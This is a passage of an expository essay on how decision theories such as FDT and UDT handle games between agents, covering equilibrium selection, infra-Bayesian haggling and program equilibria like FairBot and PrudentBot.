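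Asymmetry can cause problems for FDT even when the players are copies of one agent. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* gives an example in which a deterministic agent plays against her clone. One is randomly assigned to be the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns her role, and they cannot communicate. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the guard gets 1 more than she would if the payoffs were symmetric. The first number in each cell is the inmate's payoff.

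| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Under the FDT formula, the guard sets her function's output for the observation "guard". The inmate's move depends on a different node, the output for the observation "inmate". One function can consistently return "defect" for guards and "cooperate" for inmates, so neither node is downstream of the other. The guard therefore treats the inmate's move as independent of hers and defects, because this gets her 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons in the same way and also defects. The inmate gets −1 and the guard gets 0, when they could have had 3 and 4 by cooperating.

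An agent who knew that this game was coming would want to stop following FDT before the game began. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves criticize CDT for advising its followers to change how they decide. Adding to the graph a computation that both outputs depend on doesn't help, because setting the guard's output doesn't change anything upstream of it.

Dai found the same fault in UDT 1.0, and his remedy works here too. A commenter pointed out that the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer already includes this remedy. In that version, the agent sets a single node for her policy, upstream of both outputs. The post's author accepted the correction, and the objection now applies only to the formula in the main text of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

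The remedy assumes that a single agent can rank the policies before she knows her role. With an even chance of each role, she expects 3.5 if both cooperate, −0.5 if both defect, and 0.5 if only one cooperates, so she chooses to cooperate in both roles. Once she learns that she is the guard, she must still give equal weight to the inmate's payoff, although she will never receive it. The same attitude leads a follower of UDT to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. The best policy also depends on the odds. If she cared only about what her original self would get, and that self had a 90% chance of becoming the guard, the best policy would be for the inmate to cooperate and the guard to defect. She would then get 4.9 on average, compared with 3.9 if both cooperated.

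The two players in the dilemma with 9 and 10 may never have been in such a position. If different people built them for different purposes, neither was ever unsure which of the two she would be. A commenter on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* tried to supply such a position by imagining a TDT agent who has just woken up and whose utility function is in a sealed envelope she has not yet opened. Before she reads it, she can commit to cooperating with everyone else who is ever in the same position. Wide cooperation probably raises total utility, and therefore her own expected utility, whatever the envelope contains.

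This gives a sensible answer in the dilemma if she adds up the payoffs as they stand. The total is 17 if both contribute, 9 or 8 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. But a utility function has no natural scale, and multiplying all of player 2's payoffs by 20 would leave her preferences unchanged. The total would then be 188 if both contributed and 199 if only player 1 did, so the agent with the envelope would choose to have player 1 contribute alone. Any factor above 9 has this effect. To reach the same decision, the two agents would need to agree on how to weigh their goals against each other and on how likely each utility function was to be in the envelope, and if they already agreed on these things, they would have little left to bargain over.

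### Cheating and punishment

The economist Robin Hanson was unimpressed when Dai said that UDT seemed to solve every case of time inconsistency with a single agent. Time inconsistency arises when someone wants to commit to a later act that she will not want to perform when the time comes. Hanson observed that the ordinary cases in game theory all involve several agents. He and Dai discussed a game in which A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, which would lower B's own payoff too. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's first.

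| | B punishes cheating | B lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **A cheats** | −2, −4 | 2, −3 |
| **A does not cheat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

By backward induction, A cheats and B doesn't punish. Once A has cheated, punishing would lower B's payoff from −3 to −4. A foresees that B won't punish and cheats, because 2 is better than 0.

Under UDT, B compares policies instead of taking the cheating as given. When A can predict her, A cheats if her policy is to let cheating pass, and B gets −3. If her policy is to punish, A expects −2 from cheating and does not cheat, so B gets 0. B therefore adopts the policy of punishing.

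But A can use the same argument. Suppose A's policy is to cheat whatever he predicts about B. If B predicts this, she will see that punishing him can't deter him and only lowers her payoff by 1. She won't punish him, so he will get 2, whereas he gets 0 if his policy is not to cheat. A therefore adopts the policy of cheating regardless. Each has reasoned as though the other would respond to a policy already in place. If both act on this reasoning, A cheats, B punishes, and they get −2 and −4, the worst result for each.

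The game has two stable outcomes, both Nash equilibria. In one, A cheats and B lets it pass. In the other, B would punish cheating, so A doesn't cheat. (A one-half chance of punishment is enough to make cheating worth no more than 0 to A.) Game theorists usually reject the second equilibrium because it rests on a threat that B would not want to carry out. They require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. A follower of UDT can carry out such a threat, so this objection no longer applies, but UDT gives no reason to reject the first equilibrium. Dai accepted that backward induction no longer seemed reasonable under UDT, and said it was unclear what could replace it in narrowing down the possible solutions.

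Yudkowsky also asked what B should do if A cheats anyway. Suppose B was certain that a threat of punishment would deter A. A TDT agent who sees A cheat learns that this belief was wrong, and may no longer have a motive to punish. Yudkowsky first thought that UDT avoided the problem, since B would not update. He then began to doubt it, because B's beliefs made it logically impossible for A to cheat, and it wasn't clear what B should do under UDT in a situation she believed impossible. Someone replied that B should be uncertain about A's program, never certain and mistaken. For example, if B thinks that A will cheat with probability c in spite of the threat, the policy of punishing is worth −4c to her. She should adopt it if c is below 3/4, and she should expect to have to punish sometimes. This deals with the impossible situation, but it requires B to have a sound probability for what A's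 program will return, and A to have one for B's program.

### Dividing a pie by majority vote

With three or more agents, there may be no stable outcome. Yudkowsky took an example from Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who are getting nothing, which leaves a quarter each for the two. All six members of this new majority gain, so they vote for the new division, but another majority can overturn it in the same way.

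Three agents with 12 shares are enough to produce a cycle.

| Current division (A, B, C) | Proposed division | Who gains and votes for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 0 | 0, 7, 5 | B and C |
| 0, 7, 5 | 4, 0, 8 | A and C |
| 4, 0, 8 | 6, 6, 0 | A and B |

Every other division has the same problem, because at least one agent has some shares and the other two can vote to take those shares and split them. Even an equal division of 4 each loses to 6, 6, 0. Dai pointed out that cooperative game theory calls this situation an empty core. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on for all its members by acting together. He added that nobody seemed to have a really good solution.

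If the three agents run the same program, their similarity seems to lead naturally to an equal division, but any two of them are also similar and can both gain by leaving out the third. Their shared reasoning does not determine which two will do this. Hanson had used the example to argue that AIs bound by a constitution could never agree on how to overthrow it and shut humans out. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that and wanted a theory of what such agents would do.

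Fixing the rules for making proposals gives a definite answer. In *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, Gersbach and Pachl (2006) study three players who make proposals one after another and then choose among them by majority, with a random draw if no proposal gets a majority. They show that, under a suitable refinement of subgame perfection, equilibria exist, and that in every one the first player offers the whole cake to the second, the second offers it all back to the first, and the third is indifferent between sharing it with the first and sharing it with the second. This result is odd enough to suggest that it depends more on the rules than on anything about fair division. It also assumes that each player will treat earlier proposals as fixed, and a follower of UDT has grounds to reject that kind of reasoning.

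### Equilibrium selection without a common prior

Demski argues that these are not isolated puzzles, and that UDT gives an agent no means of equilibrium selection. He thinks that the theory makes clear sense for a single agent who can list the possible courses of events in advance. It also does well against opponents who update. In a game of chicken, for example, a UDT agent can adopt the policy of always driving straight, and an opponent who learns of this policy and takes it as given will swerve. But if both drivers follow UDT, neither takes the other's policy as given. Demski compares them to two people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. (Each also has a reason to fix her policy before the other does, which can lead to a race to commit first.)

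Other agents also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use what they have learned. A driver on a narrow road keeps left because she has seen other drivers keep left. A UDT agent could adopt the policy of keeping to whichever side the others use, since a policy can also depend on evidence. But she would have to compare it with the policy of always keeping right and letting the others adapt. Which policy is better depends on how the others respond to each, and she has to judge this from her prior, before she has learned anything about them.

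Two agents might manage this if they started from the same prior, since each could then work out what the other would conclude. That assumption is natural for two copies of one agent, but Demski sees no good reason to make it for agents with separate origins. People's beliefs are similar enough for many practical purposes because they have spent a long time learning about the same world. But under UDT each agent chooses a policy after setting aside what she has learned, which is what made her beliefs resemble the other's. The agent with the sealed envelope has the same difficulty. She can commit herself to cooperating with everyone who reasons from behind the same veil of ignorance, but she can't tell from there which agents those are.

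Demski claims that agents generally have to learn which equilibrium they are in. In most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium, they play the game many times, or imagine doing so, and adjust to what the others have done. This repetition makes cooperation possible but does not make it likely. A set of results known as the folk theorem shows that when patient players repeat a game indefinitely, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player more than she could guarantee on her own. In the dilemma with 9 and 10, each player can guarantee 0 by never contributing. Average payoffs of 8 and 9 can therefore be stable, as can 8.8 and 1, or 0.1 and 0.1.

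He still thinks it wise for an agent not to update on ordinary evidence such as a coin toss, but he doubts that she should treat the results of her own reasoning the same way. He admits he is uncomfortable with such a sharp division between the two.

### Whether any theory could do better

Slepnev thought that Demski was asking for too much, because no player can be best against every opponent. Another commenter argued that if a game has several equilibria and different opponents aim for different ones, no single strategy can be the best reply to all of them. In the punishment game, A's best policy is to cheat against a B who never punishes, but not against a B who always does. Game theory also applies to animals that do not reason, such as the side-blotched lizard, whose males each follow one of three mating strategies. An agent cannot change the structure of such a game by adopting a cleverer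 decision theory.

Demski replied that he wanted a way to identify the best choice in a game given an agent's uncertainty about the other agents, not a strategy that wins against every opponent. Decision theory can already do this for an agent who is uncertain about which world she is in, even though no choice is best in every possible world, and he wanted other agents to be treated as one more part of that world. Nash equilibrium doesn't provide this, because it assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in. Demski's answer is a good one, because A still has to choose a policy even if none does well against every B, and under UDT he must do so using probabilities that the theory does not help him find.

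### Infra-Bayesian haggling

Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a way for learning agents to find a good equilibrium through experience. In her mathematical framework, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world's behaviour open, and the agent judges the hypothesis by the worst case it allows. In a comment on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, she said she had come to believe that such agents reach nearly Pareto efficient outcomes, at least when they play a game repeatedly. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Each agent would also get at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the others do.

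A later write-up, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, sets out an algorithm based on Kosoy's idea. Each agent starts with a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave and a prior over them. She then does the following:

1. She discards the hypotheses that her experience has contradicted.
2. From those that remain, she picks out the ones that promise her the highest payoff.
3. She selects one of these at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
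4. She follows the best policy for that hypothesis until something contradicts it, and then starts again.

The agent therefore begins by acting as if the others will give her everything she could want, and lowers her demands as they disappoint her. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents start by defecting, each hoping the other will cooperate. When neither does, they move on to less optimistic hypotheses. Some of these are "passwords", which predict that if the agent makes a particular sequence of moves, the other will then cooperate for as long as she does. If both finish their passwords at the same moment, they both begin to cooperate, and they continue because neither sees any evidence against her hypothesis.

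The outcome depends on how fast each agent's demands fall. In the dilemma with 9 and 10, suppose that the players' demands fall from 9 and 10 towards 0 at the same proportional rate. The demands first become compatible at 8.01 and 8.9, which the players can achieve if player 2 always contributes and player 1 does so 99% of the time. If player 2's demand falls only a tenth as fast, the demands become compatible at about 4 and 9.4. Both results are efficient, but the player who concedes more slowly gets more, so the split depends on the players' relative patience rather than on agreement about fairness.

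Kosoy first presented this result too strongly. In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, she wrote that infra-Bayesian agents converge to efficient outcomes. Dai asked how this would work in his puzzle with two TDT agents and one CDT agent. While answering, she found that some of her claims were wrong, and she apologised for sharing a half-finished idea. Her corrected account still gives every agent at least its maximin payoff. If a single outcome is best for everyone, as in a stag hunt, the agents should find it. In other two-player games, she expects an efficient outcome only if both players take about the same time to come down from their highest demand to their maximin payoff. If one comes down much faster, that player may settle for its maximin payoff while the other makes the best reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both would then defect.

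With more than two players, the outcome can be inefficient even in a symmetric game with identical agents, because some agents can form a coalition and stop haggling before the others have finished. In Dai's three-player puzzle, three identical hagglers all cooperate. If two lower their demands together and the third lowers its demands much more slowly, the third may defect while the other two cooperate. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

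Haggling would also end the vote over the 12 shares. If each agent began by demanding all 12 and they all lowered their demands at the same rate, two of them could agree to take 6 each once their demands fell that far, and the third would get nothing. The third could still offer one of them 7, so the cycle stops only because an agent who is getting what her hypothesis promised has no reason, under this algorithm, to try another hypothesis.

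Much of this remains unproved. The write-up proves that if the others' behaviour fits one of an agent's hypotheses, and the agent is patient enough, it will do at least as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. The claims about which outcomes the agents reach together are conjectures. The write-up also assumes that agents can recover from their experiments, which they can't do against an opponent who defects forever after a single defection. Kosoy supervised the write-up, and in a review of it she called the argument for convergence informal and said that "the jury is still very much out". She did not know whether games with more than two players always have an efficient outcome of this kind.

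The proposal supports Demski's view that agents have to reach an equilibrium by learning, since hagglers reach theirs through repeated failure. It does not yet help two agents who meet only once, although Kosoy hopes to extend it to single games between programs that can read each other's code. Dai was sceptical because, in his experience, philosophical proposals that look close to a solution tend to reveal new problems. He would also find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy answered that the prior is bound to be subjective, because an agent whose prior suits one kind of world will do worse in another.

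In this setting, however, the prior also affects how hard an agent bargains, so choosing it is a strategic decision. Kosoy considers agents who learn by trial which version of the algorithm to use. She expects them to face something like a game of chicken, where lowering their demands slowly corresponds to driving straight and lowering them quickly to swerving.

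## Cooperation by reading or simulating the other program

If two agents are programs and each can read the other's code, neither has to guess how the other reasons. Game theorists study this as a program game, in which each player submits a program, each program receives the other's code as input, and the outputs are the players' moves. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Researchers have proved what some simple programs do in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, when each program's move depends on the other's.

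### A program that recognises its own text

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. His main example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described this program in the 1980s. When both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it meets defection and gets at most 1. As with the similarity-based policies, a follower of CDT can accept this equilibrium because she is choosing which program to submit.

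Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses as its benchmark. Any payoffs that the players could produce by randomising independently are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her down to. In the dilemma with 9 and 10, this covers payoffs of 8 and 9, but also 8.8 and 1. Visible code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine which cooperative outcome the players will reach.

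The equilibrium is also fragile. If one player adds a comment to her code, or writes the same program in another language, the two programs defect against each other. A designer could give her program a list of acceptable opponents, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

### FairBot

A better program would predict what the opponent will do. It could run the opponent's code, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by using proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

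The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other. Each one's decision seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% predicted defection.

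Both FairBots cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. The proof uses Löb's theorem, by which PA proves a statement P if it proves that P is true whenever P is provable in PA. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. Suppose that PA proves "A and B".
2. Then PA proves B, so FairBot 1 finds what it is looking for and cooperates. A is therefore true.
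3. PA also proves A, so FairBot 2 cooperates, and B is true.
4. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing except the code of the two programs, so PA can prove □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
7. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The argument has the same form as the one that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10. Proving that the programs cooperate makes them cooperate, just as proving a statement about a bad choice made that statement true. Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the description of the two programs, but FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, so only a prediction of cooperation can be self-fulfilling.

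An opponent of FairBot can never get more than 3, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. The proof that they cooperate does not require them to have the same source code. Barasz and colleagues show that they can even use different axioms, as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system to which Löb's theorem applies.

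### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could safely have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues think this seems decent because we imagine CooperateBot as a person. They describe a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could in principle mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should repay the virus by spreading it. The case would be different if the virus could predict her behaviour and mutate accordingly.

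Their second program, PrudentBot, applies two tests. It cooperates if

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second test needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not even cooperate with itself.

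CooperateBot fails the second test, but FairBot and PrudentBot pass it, and the argument from Löb's theorem then works as before. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row. "Copy-matcher" is the program that cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Copy-matcher | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
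| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Copy-matcher** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. Suppose a program decides only by what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so the program can't distinguish the two and has to cooperate with both.

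No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. More generally, if two programs of this proof-based kind ever behave differently, a third program of the same kind cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues expect programs like TrollBot to be rare in practice, but they have no formal definition of a natural opponent.

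### Limited proof searches

FairBot as defined has to determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program can always do. The version in Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) searches only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none.

Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let p(k) be a statement about the limit k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose one can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold, provided f(k) grows fast enough, which in an efficient proof system only means faster than the number of digits in k. A single proof covers all these values of k. Adapting it to one value takes little more than the space needed to write that value, so for a large enough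 k the proof fits within the limit and the FairBots find it.

The programs do not need the same code or the same limit on proof length. Critch shows that if each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof within its limit that the other will cooperate, then both cooperate once the limits are large enough. Each limit may also depend on the length of the opponent's code.

Checking every string in alphabetical order would take time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds for any search order, and that programs that checked the proof of their own cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. This helps only if the designers know which proof their programs will need. Critch and colleagues list ten open problems, one of which is whether an ordinary computer could run two such programs with a general search method.

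They also study a program that seems kinder than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It never defects against a program that cooperates, so many people expect it to cooperate more easily than FairBot, which never cooperates with a program that defects. Yet two copies of it defect against each other when their limits on proof length are large. If there is a short proof that they defect, each copy finds it and defects, and Löb's theorem then supplies such a proof. With a limit of ten characters, the same program cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof of defection is that short.

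Another program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, you cooperate", which is a weaker condition than FairBot's. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other, and each cooperates with FairBot. The conditional is a material implication, so if the program were going to defect, it would be true whatever the other program did. The program has a protection much like the chicken rule, because a proof that it would defect would make the conditional provable and cause it to cooperate.

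Exact answers are still hard to get for other pairs. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot exploits the kinder program. They also do not know whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proof searches, although Barasz and colleagues had said that interested readers could construct such versions of all their programs.

### Simulating the opponent

Proofs help little against a program that is hard to analyse, such as a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) returns to the simpler idea of running the opponent's code, but gives the simulation a way to stop. With a small probability e, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

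When two of these programs meet, the first either cooperates at once or simulates the second, which then does the same. If e = 0.05, each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has about 20 nested calls on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies it, so both programs always cooperate.

Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates 5% of the time. The defector earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, when it could have had 3 by cooperating. Defecting only some of the time does not help either. An opponent that cooperates with probability p earns

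1.2 + 2.75p − 0.95p²

which rises steadily to 3 at p = 1. With these payoffs, cooperation remains the best reply as long as e is no more than 1/3. A smaller e gives defectors less but makes the chain longer. The program is slightly exploitable in a way that FairBot is not, since it averages 0.95 against a defector instead of 1.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. The end of the chain corresponds to the first round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single two-player game.

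### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

The method does not extend directly to three players. If each program simulated both of the others, with e = 0.05, each run would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process would have only about a 5% chance of ever ending. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program first draw a random number that sets its round in an imaginary repeated game. A program in the first round acts without simulating anyone. A program in a later round simulates all the players in each earlier round and responds to what they did. It assigns them to those rounds by controlling the random numbers they receive. The simulations must eventually end because each one is of an earlier round, and a simulated program cannot detect that it is being simulated.

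They prove a full folk theorem for programs that also share a source of random numbers. These programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach, including by coordinating their randomisation, if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her.

The result fails without shared random numbers, as an example with three pirates and 30 gold pieces shows. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. So two pirates can make defection unprofitable for the third, but only if both respond to it. Cooper and colleagues show that programs that use the others' code only by running it can detect a defection only from rounds after the one in which it starts. Because each program draws its round independently, full cooperation is impossible.

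1. Let t be the latest round that pirate 1 reaches at least three quarters of the time. Suppose she defects whenever she is in round t or later.
2. If the others punish her by defecting too, she still averages at least 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, which is more than 10. They must therefore punish her by hiring lawyers.
3. Pirate 2 detects her defection only if he is in round t + 1 or later. Even if pirate 3 always detects it, she gains 4 when she defects and pirate 2 misses it, and loses only 1 when he hires a lawyer. To deter her, he has to reach round t + 1 at least three quarters of the time.
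4. But pirate 2 could then defect from round t + 1 onwards. To deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach round t + 2 at least three quarters of the time.
5. This contradicts the choice of t.

With shared random numbers, all three pirates draw the same round, so a defection goes unpunished only if they draw the round in which it starts.

In some games, simulation works without shared numbers if the program takes more than one sample. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Player 1's program might simulate player 2's program once and send the money if the simulation returns $4. But if player 2's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, player 2 averages $3 when sent the money and 0.75 × $3 = $2.25 overall, which is more than the $2 from always returning $4. If player 1's program runs two independent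 simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2's overall average falls to about $1.69.

Even without shared numbers, the folk theorem holds for payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold them to, provided that each player's move adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff. The dilemma with 9 and 10 meets this condition, so simulation can sustain payoffs of 8 and 9 there, or just as well 8.8 and 1.

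### FairBot as a grim trigger

Demski thinks that proof-based programs also resemble players in a repeated game. Barasz and colleagues use a method from provability logic to calculate what such programs do. The method can be pictured as a series of rounds. In each round, "PA proves P" counts as true if P was true in every earlier round, so in the first round it counts as true for any P. The program's actual move is the one it eventually settles on.

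With this method, FairBot cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating until its opponent defects, after which it always defects. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

| Program and opponent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
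| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| "Cooperate unless proof of defection" against itself | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

The rounds help explain some of the earlier results. The kinder program defects against itself because each copy counts as having a proof of the other's defection in the first round, so both defect then and in every later round. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in the first round, so PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against it. Moving to PA+1 amounts to ignoring the first round, which is why PrudentBot's second test needs the extra axiom.

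Barasz and colleagues also describe WaitFairBot, which defects for some number of rounds and then cooperates if its opponent does so from that point on. They report that any proof-based program that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot if the wait is long enough, because WaitFairBot's early defections will already have triggered the program's own defection.

Demski thinks this supports his view that agents have to learn which equilibrium they are in. If cooperation between FairBots is really a grim trigger, it belongs to the repeated games in which almost any outcome can be stable. He offers this as an intuition, not a proof. The calculation is exact for these programs, but its rounds are steps in working out what PA proves, and the programs do not go through them. The comparison therefore shows that their cooperation has the structure of repeated play, but not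 that other agents would need experience to cooperate.

### Visible code and matching designs

All these results assume that each program is guaranteed access to the code its opponent will use, and can read or run it. Barasz and colleagues accept that a perfectly reliable exchange of code is artificial, and do not claim their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the Nash equilibrium already requires players to know a good deal about each other's strategies, and that players who can learn this much might reveal their programs instead. The assumption may be realistic for organisations that publish their rules, but the results do not apply to two agents who each have only a rough idea of how the other thinks.

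The dispute about causes arises again once the programs are running. Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their moves at the same moment. A causal decision theorist may say that each should print "defect" and collect 5. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, as logical decision theorists do in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies.

Cooperation also depends on which programs meet, but Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that three different programs all cooperate with one another: FairBot, the program that tests a conditional, and his own simulating program. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then copy that move, so Löb's theorem applies again.

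PrudentBot needs a looser test before it can join them. With e = 0.05, the simulating program defects against DefectBot only 95% of the time, so it fails a test that requires defection with certainty. If PrudentBot lowers the required probability of defection to 95% or less, the two cooperate. A stricter PrudentBot defects and earns 1.2, while the simulator earns 0.95. The copy-matcher remains incompatible with all of them.

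### From a written rule to maximising utility

The designers of FairBot and PrudentBot wrote the rule for cooperating into the code. Neither program compares payoffs or derives that cooperation would serve its goals. A general decision procedure would have to derive the cooperative move. Barasz and colleagues point out that analogous programs for other games would turn any game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't show how to resolve it.

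The closest thing to such a procedure is an agent that starts with the best outcome and looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to it. Slepnev proposed an early version, and researchers later expressed the idea in provability logic as modal UDT. The method of rounds shows how this agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself without any explicit rule about cooperation. Suppose both copies check cooperation before defection.

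- In round 1, every implication counts as proved, so each copy cooperates in the hope of getting 5. Both get 3.
- In round 2, "if I cooperate, I get 5" has failed, but "if I defect, I get 5" has not yet been false. Each defects, and both get 1.
- From round 3 on, neither move can promise 5, but "if I cooperate, I get 3" has held in every round. Both cooperate and continue to do so.

The same calculation gives a definite answer in the dilemma with 9 and 10. The agents have different goals, but both rank the four outcomes in the same order, from worst to best: contributing alone, neither contributing, both contributing, and only the other contributing. The search uses only this ranking, so both contribute and they get 8 and 9. This outcome is better than the one UDT 1.1 produced when each player carried out her part of her own favourite policy. But the agents never consider randomising, so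 they avoid the question of whether to settle on 8 and 9 or on 8.8 and 1.

The agreement between two such agents breaks easily. Suppose one checks cooperation first, the other checks defection first, and both defect by default when they find no useful proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rounds then go as follows.

| Round | First agent | Second agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 |
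| 2 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 5 and later | Defects by default | Defects by default | 1, 1 |

By round 5, each agent has received two different payoffs from each of its moves. No statement of the form "if I make this move, I get this payoff" has held in every round so far, so neither agent can prove anything useful. The order in which a program checks its options determines whether the payoff here is 3 or 1, even though that order is unrelated to the program's goals.

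The agent cannot cooperate with FairBot either. The best-first search protects the agent from spurious proofs about its own options, but it also means that PA can rule out one of the agent's actions only if the agent gets its best outcome. That outcome here is 5, which FairBot never gives an opponent. PA therefore cannot prove that the agent cooperates, so FairBot defects. PrudentBot defects for the same reason.

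In the years after the work on FairBot, MIRI's researchers moved from proofs toward probabilities, so that an agent could act on a good estimate of what the other program will do. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* explains that this change partly removed the obstacle that Löb's theorem had posed to agents trusting their own reasoning, but also took away the form of cooperation that the theorem had made possible.

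## Assigning probabilities to the outputs of programs

An agent who acts on estimates needs to know how likely another program is to return each of its outputs, and how this depends on what her own program returns. In 2009, while explaining UDT to Hanson, Dai wrote that games between several agents were still an open problem, and that the main thing missing was a theory of logical uncertainty, which would describe how different computations are logically correlated. He thought that assigning a probability to an unproved conjecture, such as that P and NP differ, was the same type of problem, and he expected a general theory to help with both.

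Nesov disagreed. He wanted to look for the answer in a logical theory of how processes interact, and thought that talk of uncertainty only confused the question. He called the concept of probability "suspect" and did not expect it to be fundamental. Dai asked what, then, to call the study of how to bet on mathematical statements that nobody can yet prove or disprove. Nesov replied that he did not know how to make such bets, except as people make any other decision, and that the logic of the problem belonged to proof theory. The later work on FairBot partly supports him, since programs that search for proofs can cooperate without using probabilities. But they need an opponent whose code they can prove things about. An agent that can prove nothing useful about its opponent still has to choose, and its choice amounts to a bet on what the opponent will do.

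### What the probabilities have to do

Suppose an agent's program S is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar program T, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent has run neither program. She needs a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to each combination of outputs.

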